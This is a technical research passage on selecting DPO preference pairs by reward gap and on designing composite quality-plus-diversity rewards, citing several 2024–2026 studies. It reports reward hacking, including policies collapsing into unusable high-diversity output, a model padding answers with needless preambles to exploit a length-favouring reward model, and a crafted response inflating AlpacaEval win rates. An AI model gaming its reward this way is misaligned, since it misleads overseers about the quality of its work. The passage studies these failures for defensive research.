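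The case for filtering and the objection to it assume different things about the scores. A score that equals the true value plus independent error is overconfident, and if the two have equal variances, a developer could roughly calibrate it by halving every gap. But halving the gaps changes no labels, and DPO uses only the labels. As long as the errors are unrelated to the text of the responses, the policy learns nothing consistent from them, and raising the threshold just leaves fewer pairs with more accurate labels.

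### Heavy tails and noisy near-ties

In the last column of the table, accuracy peaks and then collapses because almost every pair that passes a high threshold does so through a rare large error. Extreme values are far more common when errors are heavy-tailed than when they are light-tailed, as normal errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of what passes the threshold returns to the average before selection as the threshold rises. For randomly paired responses the average true gap is zero, so the filter ends up selecting for error. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead keeps growing.

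Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and the larger one's on text from a language model both looked approximately normal, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring, though both models are old, and a composite score can get a heavy tail from an unbounded auxiliary term even when the reward model's scores have none.

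Light tails are not enough either, because the result also requires independence, which Kwa and colleagues think fails in practice. Their earlier forum post, *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic?*, contains a counterexample that also applies to pairs. The true value is normal with standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Applied to reward gaps, this describes a reward model that judges clear differences perfectly and close ones badly. Keeping only pairs with a measured gap above 3 discards about 90 per cent of them, and nearly all the remaining pairs are near-ties with a large error. The remaining labels are correct 71 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent before filtering.

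A cautious developer might therefore discard the pairs with the widest gaps as well as the narrowest. *P²-DPO* (2026), which trains models that process images, similarly keeps the central 95 per cent of pairs, but ranks them by the log-probability gap under the reference model instead. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that, with 200 samples per prompt, pairing responses two standard deviations above and below the mean usually worked better than pairing the best with the worst. This would be expected if the most extreme scores contained the most error.

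### Correct labels can still teach the wrong feature

Random reward errors harm filtering less than errors that follow a pattern in the text. *CHARM* (2025) reports that reward models overvalue the responses of some language models compared with human preferences, so some of their errors do follow a pattern.

Suppose that a reward model adds one point to any response with headings, although headings make no difference to quality, and that it makes no other errors. Consider pairs where only one response has headings, and suppose the true quality gap between the two is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without a filter, the response with headings is chosen in 84 per cent of these pairs, and 34 per cent of the labels are wrong. If we keep only pairs with a reward gap of at least 2, no label is wrong. But a response with headings now qualifies with a true lead of 1, while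 one without them must lead by 3, so 99 per cent of the chosen responses have headings. The policy can therefore lower its loss by learning to write headings, and checking the labels against human judgement would not reveal the problem.

A second scorer can expose some of these pairs, provided it doesn't share the bias. Deng and colleagues found that the pair with the widest gap under one strong reward model could look ambiguous to another with similar benchmark results, and that reward-model gaps correlated only weakly with implicit gaps. Their method, BeeS, converts the gap from each source into a probability p that the label is right, capping extreme gaps first, and combines them:

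P = Π p_i / (Π p_i + Π (1 − p_i))

Two sources at 0.9 give a combined score of 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.69. If either source gives a pair zero, the pair is rejected. The implicit gaps here come from a small model trained on a sample of the data. BeeS favours large ones because it uses them as a second opinion on the pair, not as a measure of what the policy has left to learn. The formula assumes the sources err independently. If both score responses higher for having headings, it counts the same mistake twice.

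### Filtering on a composite score

With R = q + αd, diversity can play the part of the headings. The six pairs that A, B, C and D can form, at α = 0.5, are:

| Chosen over rejected | Gap in R | From quality | From diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.050 | −0.150 | +0.200 |
| A over D | 0.050 | 0 | +0.050 |
| B over D | 0.100 | −0.150 | +0.250 |
| C over B | 0.125 | −0.050 | +0.175 |
| C over A | 0.175 | −0.200 | +0.375 |
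| C over D | 0.225 | −0.200 | +0.425 |

A threshold of 0.2 keeps only the pair that prefers C (quality 0.60) over D (quality 0.80). This is one of the two pairs in which following the label loses the most quality, and it is the pair in which diversity contributes most to the reward gap. Pairing the highest-reward response with the lowest-reward one would have selected the same pair without a threshold.

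These four responses are an extreme case, because quality and diversity conflict almost perfectly. If the two are independent and roughly normal, with the spreads used earlier (0.05 for quality and 0.20 for diversity), a threshold of 0.2 keeps about a fifth of randomly formed pairs. The filter lowers the share of labels that favour the lower-quality response from 35 to 20 per cent, but it raises the share of chosen responses that are more diverse from 85 to 99.9 per cent. A policy trained on the filtered pairs therefore gets almost no examples in which the less diverse response is preferred.

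Filtering for pairs with wide gaps in R makes the labels more accurate about quality if R and q are positively correlated, and less accurate if they are negatively correlated. With these spreads, the correlation is negative when quality and diversity conflict strongly enough. When quality and diversity have a correlation of −0.7, for example, 59 per cent of labels favour the lower-quality response before filtering, and 69 per cent do so in the fifth of pairs with the widest gaps. A developer can check for this before training by computing the correlation between R and q on the sampled responses.

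### Filtering by component

The alternative is to require that the chosen response be no worse in quality. Of the six pairs, only A over D qualifies. The two responses are equal in quality and A is more diverse, so diversity breaks the tie and the label would be the same at any positive α. But the gap in R is only 0.05, so no pair would remain for training if we also required a gap of at least 0.2.

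Filtering discards fewer pairs when quality and diversity don't conflict. If they are independent, the quality condition keeps 65 per cent of pairs, and both conditions together keep about 16 per cent. At a correlation of −0.7, the quality condition alone keeps 41 per cent. Even with a single score, a threshold can discard most pairs. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, raising the minimum gap from one point to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815.

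Filtering by reward gap also changes the makeup of the dataset, because prompts whose responses all score alike drop out. In the same study, a stronger teacher model wrote the chosen response in about 30 per cent of pairs at the two lowest thresholds and in 35 to 38 per cent at the higher ones. With a composite score, the filter would tend to keep prompts that allow very different answers and remove factual questions.

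Filtering by component means trusting q instead of R. If half the variance in the measured quality gap is error, and diversity is independent with the spreads above, then the chosen response is truly worse in about 23 per cent of the pairs that pass the quality condition. Consistent errors in q are more serious. For example, if q is an answer checker, a correct solution followed by filler passes the quality condition and wins on diversity. A over D could be such a pair.

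Even if q is calibrated in advance, it may be inaccurate on the pairs that survive filtering. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) notes more generally that calibration on a reference distribution need not hold on the pairs a selection rule picks. The risk is especially high for rules that favour diversity, because they tend to pick unusual text, on which Dai and colleagues found reward models less accurate.

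Some developers add a minimum score for the chosen response. One rule in *DharmaOCR* (2026), which trains models to transcribe documents, admits a pair if the better transcription scores at least 900 and leads by at least 200. The minimum excludes pairs in which a poor response is chosen because the other one is terrible, a problem that can't be detected from the gap or the comparison alone.

### Losses that use the size of the gap

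A hard cut-off discards pairs just below the threshold and weights all pairs above it equally. Some methods instead keep the pairs and include the gap in the loss. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) introduces one such method, reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO). According to the report, DPO ignores the size of the gap, so it unnecessarily "unlearned" some rejected responses that were only slightly worse than the chosen ones.

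RPO gives each pair a target. Let a be the gap between the policy's implicit rewards and b the reward model's gap times a constant η. The loss is

σ(b) log(σ(b) / σ(a)) + (1 − σ(b)) log((1 − σ(b)) / (1 − σ(a)))

This is the KL divergence between two predictions of which response a rater would prefer, one based on the reward model and one on the policy. It is zero when a = b, and it pushes the policy back if a overshoots b. With η = 1 and β = 0.1, RPO therefore stops when the odds of B over A have risen 1.65-fold, the same rise as in reinforcement learning.

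NVIDIA applied RPO after a DPO stage, using 300,000 pairs and filtering the chosen responses for quality less strictly than it had for DPO. It ran three rounds, each starting from the previous checkpoint and using it as the reference model. On a test of verifiable instructions, the share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction rose from 61.7 per cent after DPO to 78.2 after one round of RPO and 79.9 after three. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.5 to 92.3 per cent. These large gains can't be credited to the RPO loss alone, because the RPO stage also added data and training, and the report has no run that continued with DPO on the same pairs.

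RPO fixes the problem of small gaps but not that of a flawed score. If it fits all six composite gaps exactly, it produces the same policy as reinforcement learning on R would, with C as the most common response. Because the loss fits the observed gap and not just its sign, the size of random errors also matters again. If truth and error had equal variances, the targets would be about twice as large as they should be, and η = 0.5 would roughly correct them.

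Other losses change how hard each pair pushes, and they disagree about which pairs deserve emphasis. IPO, as Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, explains, has a single target of 0.5 for every implicit reward gap. That restrains pairs whose true gap is wider and exaggerates pairs whose true gap is narrower, including all six in the example: at β = 0.1, the target corresponds to a 148-fold rise in the odds. Rho's own method, MADPO, trains a reward model and then multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by a weight

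w = σ(c · gap) / σ(gap)

where c is above 1 for gaps smaller than a chosen value and below 1 for larger ones. (For a pair that the reward model ranks strongly the other way, w is 1, which keeps a likely labelling mistake from dominating the update.) Rho regards small gaps as subtle, informative preferences and large ones as easy examples that invite overfitting.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*. Their examples are suggestions for relieving stress at work. Outdoor exercise at weekends scores 0.9 and stretching during breaks 0.8, so a label preferring one to the other means little. Talking to friends scores 0.8 and drinking more alcohol 0.1, so that label is clear. Their loss, −log σ(m − γ), where m is the implicit reward gap, sets a larger target γ for pairs with a large gap and a smaller one for ambiguous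 pairs. The policy's own gap determines γ, so the loss would push more strongly towards a preference that the policy has learned by mistake.

Both papers report improvements over DPO. Rho tested MADPO on human comparisons of summaries. Sun and colleagues used a reward model to score five responses and paired the highest with the lowest, so the higher-scoring response always wins. MADPO's weights would not create a finite target on such pairs, because they do so only when labels vary as human choices do, sometimes favouring the lower-scoring response.

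With a composite score, neither reading of a small gap is safe. B scores 0.05 higher than A, and A scores 0.05 higher than D. A and D are equally good and differ slightly in diversity, while B loses 0.15 to A on quality but gains 0.20 on diversity. A training loss that uses only the total score treats the two pairs the same way.

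## What have experiments with reward-gap filters found?

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 tested rules that select preference pairs by the gap between the two responses' reward scores. DPO generally worked better when the chosen response clearly outscored the rejected one, but widening the gap further did not consistently improve results. Removing pairs that an independent reward model ranked in the opposite order also helped slightly. All five measured win rates or benchmark scores, not reward hacking, and none filtered on a score that included a diversity term.

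### The same gap can give very different results

*Finding the Sweet Spot* ran the most systematic test. It sampled 200 responses to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and scored them with ArmoRM. For each prompt, it selected seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. It then trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters separately on each of the 21 possible pairings, producing 84 policies. Every policy was trained on one pair per prompt, so the amount of data didn't vary with the reward gap, whereas it does when a filter discards pairs.

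The comparison of policies used AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions, and a win rate that corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 23.75 per cent before training. Training on pairs of responses two standard deviations above and below the mean reward raised this to 48.18 per cent. When the rejected response was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the score rose only to 34.63 per cent. The pairs with a smaller gap therefore still improved the model, but by about 11 points rather than about 24.

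The researchers repeated some of the pairings with 400 responses per prompt. If scores are roughly normal, the highest and lowest of 400 lie about three standard deviations from the mean, so the results can be arranged by approximate gap:

| Gap in standard deviations | Win rate, chosen response is the highest of 400 | Win rate, chosen response is two standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
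| 1 | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| 2 | 42.3% | 46.8% |
| 3 | 48.2% | 48.4% |
| 4 | 48.3% | 50.7% |
| 5 | 49.1% | 39.4% |
| 6 | 42.0% | – |

In each column, the win rate rises with the reward gap until the last entry, where the rejected response is the lowest-scoring of the 400. There, the win rate drops by 7 points in one column and 11 in the other. Two pairings have gaps of about five standard deviations, so a filter based only on the gap can't distinguish them, but their win rates differ by almost ten points.

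With 200 samples and the rejected response two standard deviations below the mean, the win rate stayed between 48.11 and 48.26 per cent whether the chosen response was two, three or four standard deviations above the mean or the highest-scoring of all. But when the chosen response was the highest-scoring, moving the rejected one from two to three standard deviations below the mean cut the win rate from 48.12 to 44.10 per cent. This difference doesn't fit the idea that extreme scores do harm because they contain the most error, since very high-scoring chosen responses should then be harmful too. Perhaps the lowest-scoring responses are so obviously broken that learning to avoid them teaches the policy little about ordinary answers.

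The paper attributes the drop to overfitting, because the best-against-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss but not the best policy. It also argues on theoretical grounds that a very wide reward gap leaves DPO with little to learn. However, that argument puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which doesn't contain them.

The harm grows with the number of samples, because the lowest of many responses is more extreme than the lowest of a few. Under the best-against-worst rule, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 45.2 per cent with 5 samples, 46.9 with 20, 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400. To fix this, the researchers choose the best of all the samples but reject the worst of only five. They treat the worst of five as a stand-in for the response two standard deviations below the mean, although with normal scores it averages only 1.2 below. This difference seems to matter little, since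 under the new rule extra samples up to 200 improved all four models, apart from a slight drop in one between 100 and 200.

### Stricter thresholds, similar win rates

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* tested a filter with an explicit threshold, which kept pairs of responses whose ratings differed by at least a set amount. For each prompt, GPT-4o rated several responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model in training, and one of its own on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers ran three rounds of DPO at each threshold, sampling new responses in each round.

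| Minimum gap | Pairs | Average rating of rejected responses | Average length of trained model's answers (characters) | Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 2,978 | 36.60% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 2,931 | 37.72% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 2,619 | 38.99% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 2,551 | 37.38% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 2,542 | 38.13% |

Training raised the win rate from the untrained model's 31.71 per cent by five to seven points at every threshold. The strictest filter kept about one eightieth as many pairs as the loosest, and the model trained on them did no worse. In the study's main runs, each round went through its pairs once, in batches of 32. If the threshold runs did the same, the strictest one made about 60 updates in total, compared with several thousand for the loosest.

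Pairs with a wide gap may be so much more useful that a few of them can replace many others. Or a short training run on any sensible pairs may produce most of the gain, in which case the threshold hardly matters. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the number of pairs changed along with the gap. A run on 1,815 random pairs from the loosest setting would have helped.

Small differences between the rows mean little, because the researchers ran each setting only once. In a separate set of experiments, they trained the same model with the same threshold of two but different scripts, and it reached 43.90 per cent. That is six points above the corresponding row, while the rows in the table differ by at most 2.4 points.

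The study compares looser and stricter filters but has no run without a filter, so it doesn't show whether filtering helps. According to the study, Rosset and colleagues, who devised this training method in 2024, compared filtering with training on all pairs and found that filtering helped.

The trained model's answers were shorter at stricter thresholds. This may reflect less padding, or it may be because a model trained with fewer updates stays closer to its original length, which was 2,237 characters here. The study also partly attributes the shorter answers to GPT-4o's responses, which were typically shorter and made up a larger share of the chosen responses at thresholds of three and above.

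In their main runs, the researchers also adjusted the threshold to correct for a suspected bias. A pair normally needed a gap of two points, but one point was enough if the model's own response beat GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own text highly. Lowering the threshold for the responses a judge underrates is sensible, since a single threshold would make the bias worse. The researchers don't report the adjustment's effect.

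### Discarding labels that a second scorer disputes

A gap filter can also use a score that was not used to label the pairs. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) took this approach with five public DPO datasets, scoring both responses in every pair with FsfairX, a reward model based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. In four of the datasets, FsfairX gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70–80 per cent of pairs. The proportion was higher in the fifth, which consists of programming tasks, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easier to recognise.

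This doesn't mean that 20–30 per cent of the labels are wrong, because even a perfect reward model would disagree with many human labels on close pairs. Djuhera and colleagues also note that UltraFeedback's creators found only 59–68 per cent agreement with human raters. In HelpSteer, another of the datasets, most reward gaps were close to zero, so many pairs had no clear winner.

The researchers then removed every pair on which FsfairX disagreed with the label. This amounts to a gap filter with a threshold of zero, because it keeps any pair in which the preferred response scores higher, however small the gap. They trained one model based on Llama 3.1 8B and another based on Qwen 2.5 7B, and averaged the scores from 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

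| Dataset | Llama, all pairs | Llama, filtered | Qwen, all pairs | Qwen, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

The average score rose in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. This is the best evidence in the five studies that filtering beats using all the pairs. Unlike AlpacaEval, the benchmarks don't rely on a judge model's ratings. There was no comparison with a random subset of the same size, so it's unclear whether the gains came from removing disputed labels or from training on fewer pairs.

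The filter did less well when it was the only selection rule for a mixture of the five datasets. Training on that mixture gave averages of 51.74 for Llama and 57.77 for Qwen, both below the scores for unfiltered TuluDPO. Llama scored 13.82 on a set of harder math problems, compared with 22.66 after training on TuluDPO. The filter may not have caused these lower scores, because the mixture's prompts also differed from TuluDPO's, and Djuhera and colleagues don't report a run on the unfiltered mixture.

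The best results came from combining the reward filter with rules about prompt quality and task type. With this recipe, Llama averaged 56.04 and the other model 62.05, and leaving out the reward-based step lowered both averages by about three points. A filter can improve the labels while damaging the mix of tasks. The first version of the recipe kept too few information-seeking and reasoning prompts, and both models followed instructions less well than after training on TuluDPO. Adding 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs raised Llama's average from 54.16 to 55.36, and another 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs raised it to 56.04.

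### Selecting pairs with small implicit gaps

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Its researchers argue that pairs with a small implicit reward gap are the most instructive because they produce larger updates. They measured the gaps with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, kept the 10 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps, and used them to train a different model of the same size.

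The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The model scored 2.57 per cent before training. SDPO, a rival method, favours pairs with a large implicit gap and high reward-model confidence.

| Dataset | Lowest 10% of implicit gaps | Random 10% | 10% chosen by SDPO | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92% | 16.58% | 16.58% | 17.84% |
| Skywork | 20.56% | 19.60% | 17.46% | 18.13% |
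| UltraFeedback | 18.41% | 17.53% | 16.69% | 18.44% |
| RLHFlow | 19.85% | 18.57% | 18.09% | 18.74% |

Selecting pairs with low reward gaps beat random selection on every dataset, but only by about one point. A random 10 per cent of the pairs also came within 1.5 points of the full dataset each time, and beat it on Skywork. The finding that 10 per cent is enough therefore reflects how little data DPO needs on this test more than it reflects the selection rule. This is why other filtering studies need a random subset for comparison.

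The researchers' argument is about pairs with gaps just above zero, where the selecting model barely prefers the chosen response. But their rule ranks pairs by the signed gap, so it first selects those on which the model most strongly prefers the rejected response. If the model disagrees with the labels about as often as FsfairX did, it disagrees with the label on every pair in the selected tenth. Djuhera and colleagues' filter would discard pairs like these, and both studies include UltraFeedback among their datasets.

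Both rules could still help. Some disputed pairs are mislabeled, and training on them does harm. Others are especially useful because they are labeled correctly and show a preference that the selecting model has failed to learn. Neither study checked the labels by hand to find out how common each case was.

The researchers also trained reward models on the selected pairs and measured their accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. On three of the four datasets, the model trained on low-gap pairs did worse at reasoning than the one trained on random pairs. On Skywork, its accuracy at reasoning was 61 per cent, compared with 63 for random pairs and 84 for the full dataset. It did much better than the random-pair model on difficult chat comparisons, with 78 per cent accuracy compared with 64.

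Selecting only pairs with even lower gaps made the reward model worse. With SHP, training on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest gaps gave an overall accuracy of 62.8 per cent, compared with 70.6 per cent for the lowest 10 per cent and 71.1 per cent for the lowest 15 per cent. Accuracy changed little as the selection grew from there to the full dataset. The most strongly disputed pairs may contain the most labelling mistakes, but 5 per cent may also have been too little data.

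Low-gap selection also favoured longer responses. On Skywork, the chosen responses averaged 2,198 tokens, compared with 2,057 in the full dataset. Selecting the longest 10 per cent of pairs gave a reward-model accuracy of 73.0 per cent, compared with 71.9 per cent for random pairs and 75.9 per cent for low-gap pairs. Length could therefore explain part of low-gap selection's advantage, but not most of it.

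### Dropping pairs that the policy has already learned

The method RePO filters by implicit gap during training instead of beforehand. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, define the implicit reward of a response as its average log-probability per token under the policy, with no reference model. If M is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, the loss for a pair is

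max(0, γ − M)

A pair contributes to training only while M is below the cut-off γ. Once the policy separates the two responses by more than γ, the loss is zero, though the pair contributes again if the gap falls back below γ. DPO has no such stopping point on pairs with a fixed label.

A lower γ means stricter filtering. As Wu and colleagues raised γ from 0 towards 1, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 first improved and then declined, for both an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. If γ is too low, the policy stops learning from pairs too soon, and if it is too high, training keeps pushing apart responses the policy already separates well. In one run, the share of pairs with no effect grew from 48 per cent at step 200 to 58 per cent at step 400, and the model still performed at its best.

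Wu and colleagues also found that the average implicit gap across the training pairs kept growing as they raised γ, even after the win rate had started to fall. They suggest that separating the responses too far risks reward hacking.

RePO doesn't protect against wrong labels. If the policy doesn't learn a mislabelled pair, M stays below γ and the pair keeps its full weight throughout training. A variant, RePO++, gives more weight to the pairs that the policy separates least, so it would give even more weight to any mislabelled pairs among them.

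### Do different definitions of the gap explain the conflict?

Wu and colleagues trained RePO on data from the developers of SimPO, an earlier method. According to *Finding the Sweet Spot*, each pair in that data matched the highest-scoring of five responses with the lowest. RePO therefore started from pairs with the widest available reward-model gap and dropped them once their implicit gap also became wide. Selecting for a wide reward-model gap and filtering out wide implicit gaps largely worked together in one training run, much as the two gaps do in Huang and colleagues' formula.

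Different definitions don't explain the whole conflict, because researchers also disagree about what the implicit gap means. SDPO and Deng and colleagues' BeeS both favour large implicit gaps, but the difficulty-based method beat SDPO on all four datasets by selecting small ones. A small or negative implicit gap can indicate a useful training example or a bad label, and which is more common probably depends on the dataset and on the model used to measure the gap.

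An experiment could separate these explanations by computing both gaps for the same pairs, dividing the pairs into four groups (both gaps wide, both narrow, and the two mixed cases), and training on equal numbers from each. None of the five studies did this. *Finding the Sweet Spot* comes closest to isolating the reward-model gap because it kept the number of pairs constant, but it didn't measure implicit gaps.

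### Win rates don't measure reward hacking

None of the five studies shows whether filtering reduces reward hacking, because none compared policies trained with and without a filter by rating their new responses on both the filtering score and an independent measure of quality. A higher win rate is encouraging, but a policy can also raise it by exploiting the judge. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* cites an extreme case in which a model that gave the same specially crafted response to every question reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.

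That study's results depend heavily on GPT-4o, which wrote some of the responses, rated all the candidates, judged the evaluation and was one of the two opponents. If GPT-4o overrates some feature of an answer, the filter would favour that feature and the evaluation would reward the policy for learning it.

The same study contains the clearest sign of possible hacking in a filtered run, a large increase in answer length. Over three rounds of training with the threshold of two, Mistral 7B Instruct's average answer grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters. In the last round, the length rose by 40 per cent. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o increased from 13.62 to 18.44 per cent, but against an older version of GPT-4 it fell from 38.67 to 38.20. The researchers say that longer answers alone don't demonstrate reward hacking, although hacking would produce the same pattern. The filter didn't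 prevent the growth, and without an unfiltered run for comparison, nobody can say whether the filter slowed it.

The decline in RePO's win rate at high cut-offs is also ambiguous, because ordinary overfitting to the training pairs would look the same.

How these filters would work with a diversity term is an open question. ArmoRM and GPT-4o's rating scale each combine several criteria, but neither rewards a response for being different from the others. A gap filter on q + αd can leave almost no pairs in which the less diverse response is chosen, and these experiments don't show what a policy would learn from such data. Researchers could test this directly by training one policy on the pairs with the widest composite gaps and another on a random sample of the same size. An independent judge would then rate the quality of both policies' answers, and the researchers would check whether any added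 diversity was useful or just filler.

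## Which reward designs make an auxiliary term harder to exploit?

Filtering discards some of the pairs that the composite score has labelled, without changing the score. Designers can also change the score so that diversity adds little or nothing when quality is poor. In experiments, rewarding diversity only in responses that pass a quality test prevented severe collapses. But neither this design nor the others that researchers have tried stops a policy from adding filler that doesn't lower the quality score.

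### How a sum, a product and a gate rank the same pair

Suppose response E is sound but conventional, with quality 0.80 and diversity 0.30. Response F is unusual and mostly irrelevant, with quality 0.20 and diversity 1.00. A *gate* adds the diversity term only if quality reaches a threshold, here 0.50.

| Design | Reward | E | F | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | q + d | 1.10 | 1.20 | F |
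| Product | q × d | 0.24 | 0.20 | E |
| Gate | q + d if q ≥ 0.50, otherwise q | 1.10 | 0.20 | E |

The product ranks E first by a small margin. If the reward model gave F a quality of 0.25 instead of 0.20, F would win, because twice the diversity makes up for half the quality. Under the gate, most scoring errors on F wouldn't change the winner, but one that raised its quality score to 0.50 would make its reward jump to 1.50 and put it first.

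### A quality threshold for each prompt

*Forty Shades of Blue* introduces MoDA, a reinforcement learning method that uses a gate. For each prompt, the policy writes six answers under six system prompts ("You are role 1" and so on), and GRPO trains it on the reward

R = μ tanh((s − τ) / w) + 100 · g · d + penalties

where s is the reward model's score, τ is the threshold, and g is 1 if s reaches τ and 0 otherwise. The diversity term d is half the cosine distance to the most similar of the other five answers. An answer with a near-duplicate earns almost nothing, so a few clusters of duplicates can't score highly, as they can when the term is an average distance. The penalties apply to excessive length, the wrong language, and formatting errors or mentions of the assigned role.

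The threshold differs between prompts. Before training, the researchers sample five responses to each prompt from the original model, score them, and set

τ = lowest score + c · (highest score − mean score)

where c is a constant. If scores are roughly normal and c is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.6 standard deviations below the original model's average, and roughly 70 per cent of that model's responses would pass. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt raises the threshold by the same amount, so the gate still works with a reward model whose scores mean something only relative to each other.

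The first part of the reward always lies between −μ and μ. How quickly it levels off is set by w, which depends on the spread of the five scores. If μ is 0.5, as the researchers' settings suggest, a difference of 0.005 in d outweighs any difference in quality between two responses that pass. The gate discourages the policy from falling below the threshold but gives it little incentive to stay far above.

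To test the gate, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on plain weighted sums of quality and diversity. The table shows average accuracy on seven general benchmarks and diversity on open-ended prompts, measured as the average distance between sentence embeddings.

| Training reward | Accuracy without role prompts | Accuracy with role prompts | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
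| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Sum, diversity weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Sum, diversity weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Sum, diversity weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| Gate, diversity weight 100 | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

Five of the benchmarks are multiple-choice or yes/no tests, where guessing would score far above 5 per cent. The models trained with heavily weighted sums had therefore mostly stopped giving usable answers, while their measured diversity approached that of unrelated texts. This is strong evidence of reward hacking, although the researchers didn't classify the outputs. A developer who tested these models only without the role prompts would have missed the collapse.

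The sum with a weight of 1 did nearly as well as the gate. The gate's main advantage may be that it tolerates a badly chosen weight, as the researchers argue, but they report the gate at only one weight. The comparison may have removed the penalties along with the gate. The main results give a different diversity for MoDA on the same kind of prompt, 0.482, perhaps because they come from a longer run.

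The gate doesn't block exploits that the reward model scores above the threshold. MoDA's reward model favours long answers, and during training GLM-4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, started adding needless preambles such as "As a model..." to its answers. Its quality score on NoveltyBench, a test of response variety, fell from 4.14 to about 2.7. Deleting the preambles raised the score to 3.30, so they accounted for about 40 per cent of the loss. The length penalty starts at 512 tokens, so it doesn't penalise a short preamble on a short answer.

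GLM-4-9B also often switched languages, and the researchers had to raise the language penalty at least a hundredfold. They report that quality sometimes drops without this penalty, but give no figures. In another run, they let the 8-billion-parameter model reason before answering. Its diversity on NoveltyBench rose from 0.258 to 0.800 and its quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39, as one would expect if the gate protects only a minimum level of quality.

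### Bonuses for correct answers only

When a checker can tell right answers from wrong ones, correctness can serve as the gate. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVER, which trains models on competition mathematics. One of its diversity measures is how little a solution's wording overlaps with that of the other solutions in its group, and the other is the share of the solution's formulas that appear in no other solution.

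They start from *potential-based shaping*, a way of adding a bonus without changing which policy is best. It assigns each state a number, called its potential, and rewards each step by the change in potential:

bonus = γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. In DIVER, a state is the prompt plus the text so far, and Φ is the diversity of that text. Suppose that γ = 1 and a solution's diversity is 0.3 after one sentence, 0.5 after two and 0.6 at the end. The bonuses are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.6. The intermediate values cancel, so there is no need to compute them.

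Hu and colleagues prove that the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the proof holds only if a finished solution has a potential of zero. The proof requires the bonus to lower every state's value by that state's weighted potential. A finished solution receives no further reward, so its value is zero with or without the bonus. In DIVER, however, a finished solution's potential is its diversity. Two correct solutions with diversities of 0.6 and 0.2 would both earn 1 for correctness, but with the bonus at DIVER's starting weight of 0.1, they earn 1.06 and 1.02. A policy that always writes the second solution is therefore optimal without the bonus but not with it.

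Setting the final potential to zero would repair the proof but remove the incentive for diversity. In the example, the last bonus would be −0.5 instead of 0.1. Every solution's total bonus would then be zero, and because GRPO uses only the total, the bonus would have no effect on training. DIVER's bonus is therefore an ordinary diversity bonus, and correct solutions still outscore wrong ones because it is small.

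Hu and colleagues' theorem is about the optimal policy, and it doesn't determine what a policy learns during training. They still expect reward hacking, because diversity is much easier to achieve than a correct answer, especially on hard problems. GRPO makes the problem worse, because when every solution in a group is wrong, its normalisation turns even a small difference in the diversity bonus into a full-sized update towards the more unusual solutions.

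They add three safeguards. They cap the diversity score at 0.65, reduce its weight λ during training, and give the bonus only to correct solutions:

R = correctness + λ · min(d, 0.65) if the solution is correct, otherwise 0

When every solution in a group is wrong, all the rewards are now zero and the group doesn't affect the update, but when every solution is correct, diversity alone still determines it. Reducing λ doesn't help in that case, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ out. This may be why Hu and colleagues found that performance hardly depended on λ.

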